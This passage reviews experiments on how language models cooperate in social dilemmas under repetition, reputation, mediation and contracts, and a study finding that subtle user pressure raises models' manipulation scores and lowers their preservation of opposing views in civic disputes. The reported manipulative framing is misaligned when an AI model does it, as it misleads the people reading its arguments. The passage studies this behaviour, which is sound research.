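Tewolde and colleagues tested whether new rules, which they called mechanisms, could help self-interested models cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Every combination of models played four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, a public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers added one of four mechanisms to these games.

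Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing together again after each round and could see what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see a record of their new partner's past moves. A fuller version of the record also showed the moves of that partner's earlier partners.

Under mediation, players could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. A player that delegates then can't be exploited, and it gets 2 points instead of 1 if the other player delegates too.

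Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a player that defects must pay the other 2 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, while cooperating always brings 2. Selfish players then cooperate regardless of what they expect the other to do. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users switched to the models that had earned more.

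| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, W_E is 0% on this scale, and the models scored slightly above it, so W_E − W_D is negative. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, given enough history and a high enough chance of further rounds where these matter, so W_E rises to 100%. The remaining gaps, from 20 points with contracts to 77 with the fuller reputation record, come from how the models played rather than from a limit set by incentives. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so models that expected each other to defect could still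 get stuck there.

The models' explanations suggest that they cooperated for selfish reasons, most often to maximize their own payoff. But they used reputation badly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. This gives nobody a reason to build a good reputation. More information about past partners made matters slightly worse.

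Under contracts, the models also differed in bargaining skill, which an instructed run would hide. Claude earned 56% on average, while Gemini without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this condition. These averages are uncertain because each combination of models played each game only three times.

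The simulated switching brought cooperation close to 100% because models that handled the mechanisms poorly became rare, not because any individual model improved. In Willis and colleagues' large mixed groups, similar copying spread selfish strategies instead, because individuals had no incentive to cooperate.

### Cooperation under pressure

The agents in *CoopEval* have fixed goals, but in ordinary use a person may push an agent towards one side while it works. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested seven models on ten invented civic disputes, such as where to put a shelter or how to ration water in a drought. A single assistant wrote for one side, so this was not a game between agents. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

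When the experimenters asked Claude models for a fair compromise, the answers received top marks for usefulness and preserving opposing concerns, and showed no sign of manipulation. This resembles an instructed run because the prompt directly asks for cooperation. The experimenters also asked all seven models to argue openly for one side, and then asked for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less space for the opposition. Compared with open advocacy, this subtle pressure raised the manipulation score by 1.17 points on average and lowered the score for preserving dissent by 1.67.

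Refusing an obvious request didn't predict how a model would respond to a subtle one. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request to pretend that reasonable people already agreed, but under subtle pressure its manipulation score rose from 1.0 to 2.6. A system prompt that told models to identify everyone affected and preserve opposing concerns partly offset the effect of subtle pressure. It raised GPT-5.4's score for preserving dissent from 3.2 to 4.4, still below the 5.0 it scored under open advocacy.

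Some of this drift is obedience, because the user asked for less balance. The experiment also didn't measure payoffs, so it can't show how much user pressure would reduce joint welfare. But it suggests that how a model behaves when asked directly to cooperate is a poor guide to how it will behave when its user wants an advantage. A bargaining experiment could test this by telling both agents to maximize joint welfare, then repeating the game with messages from each agent's user urging it to get a little more for their own side.
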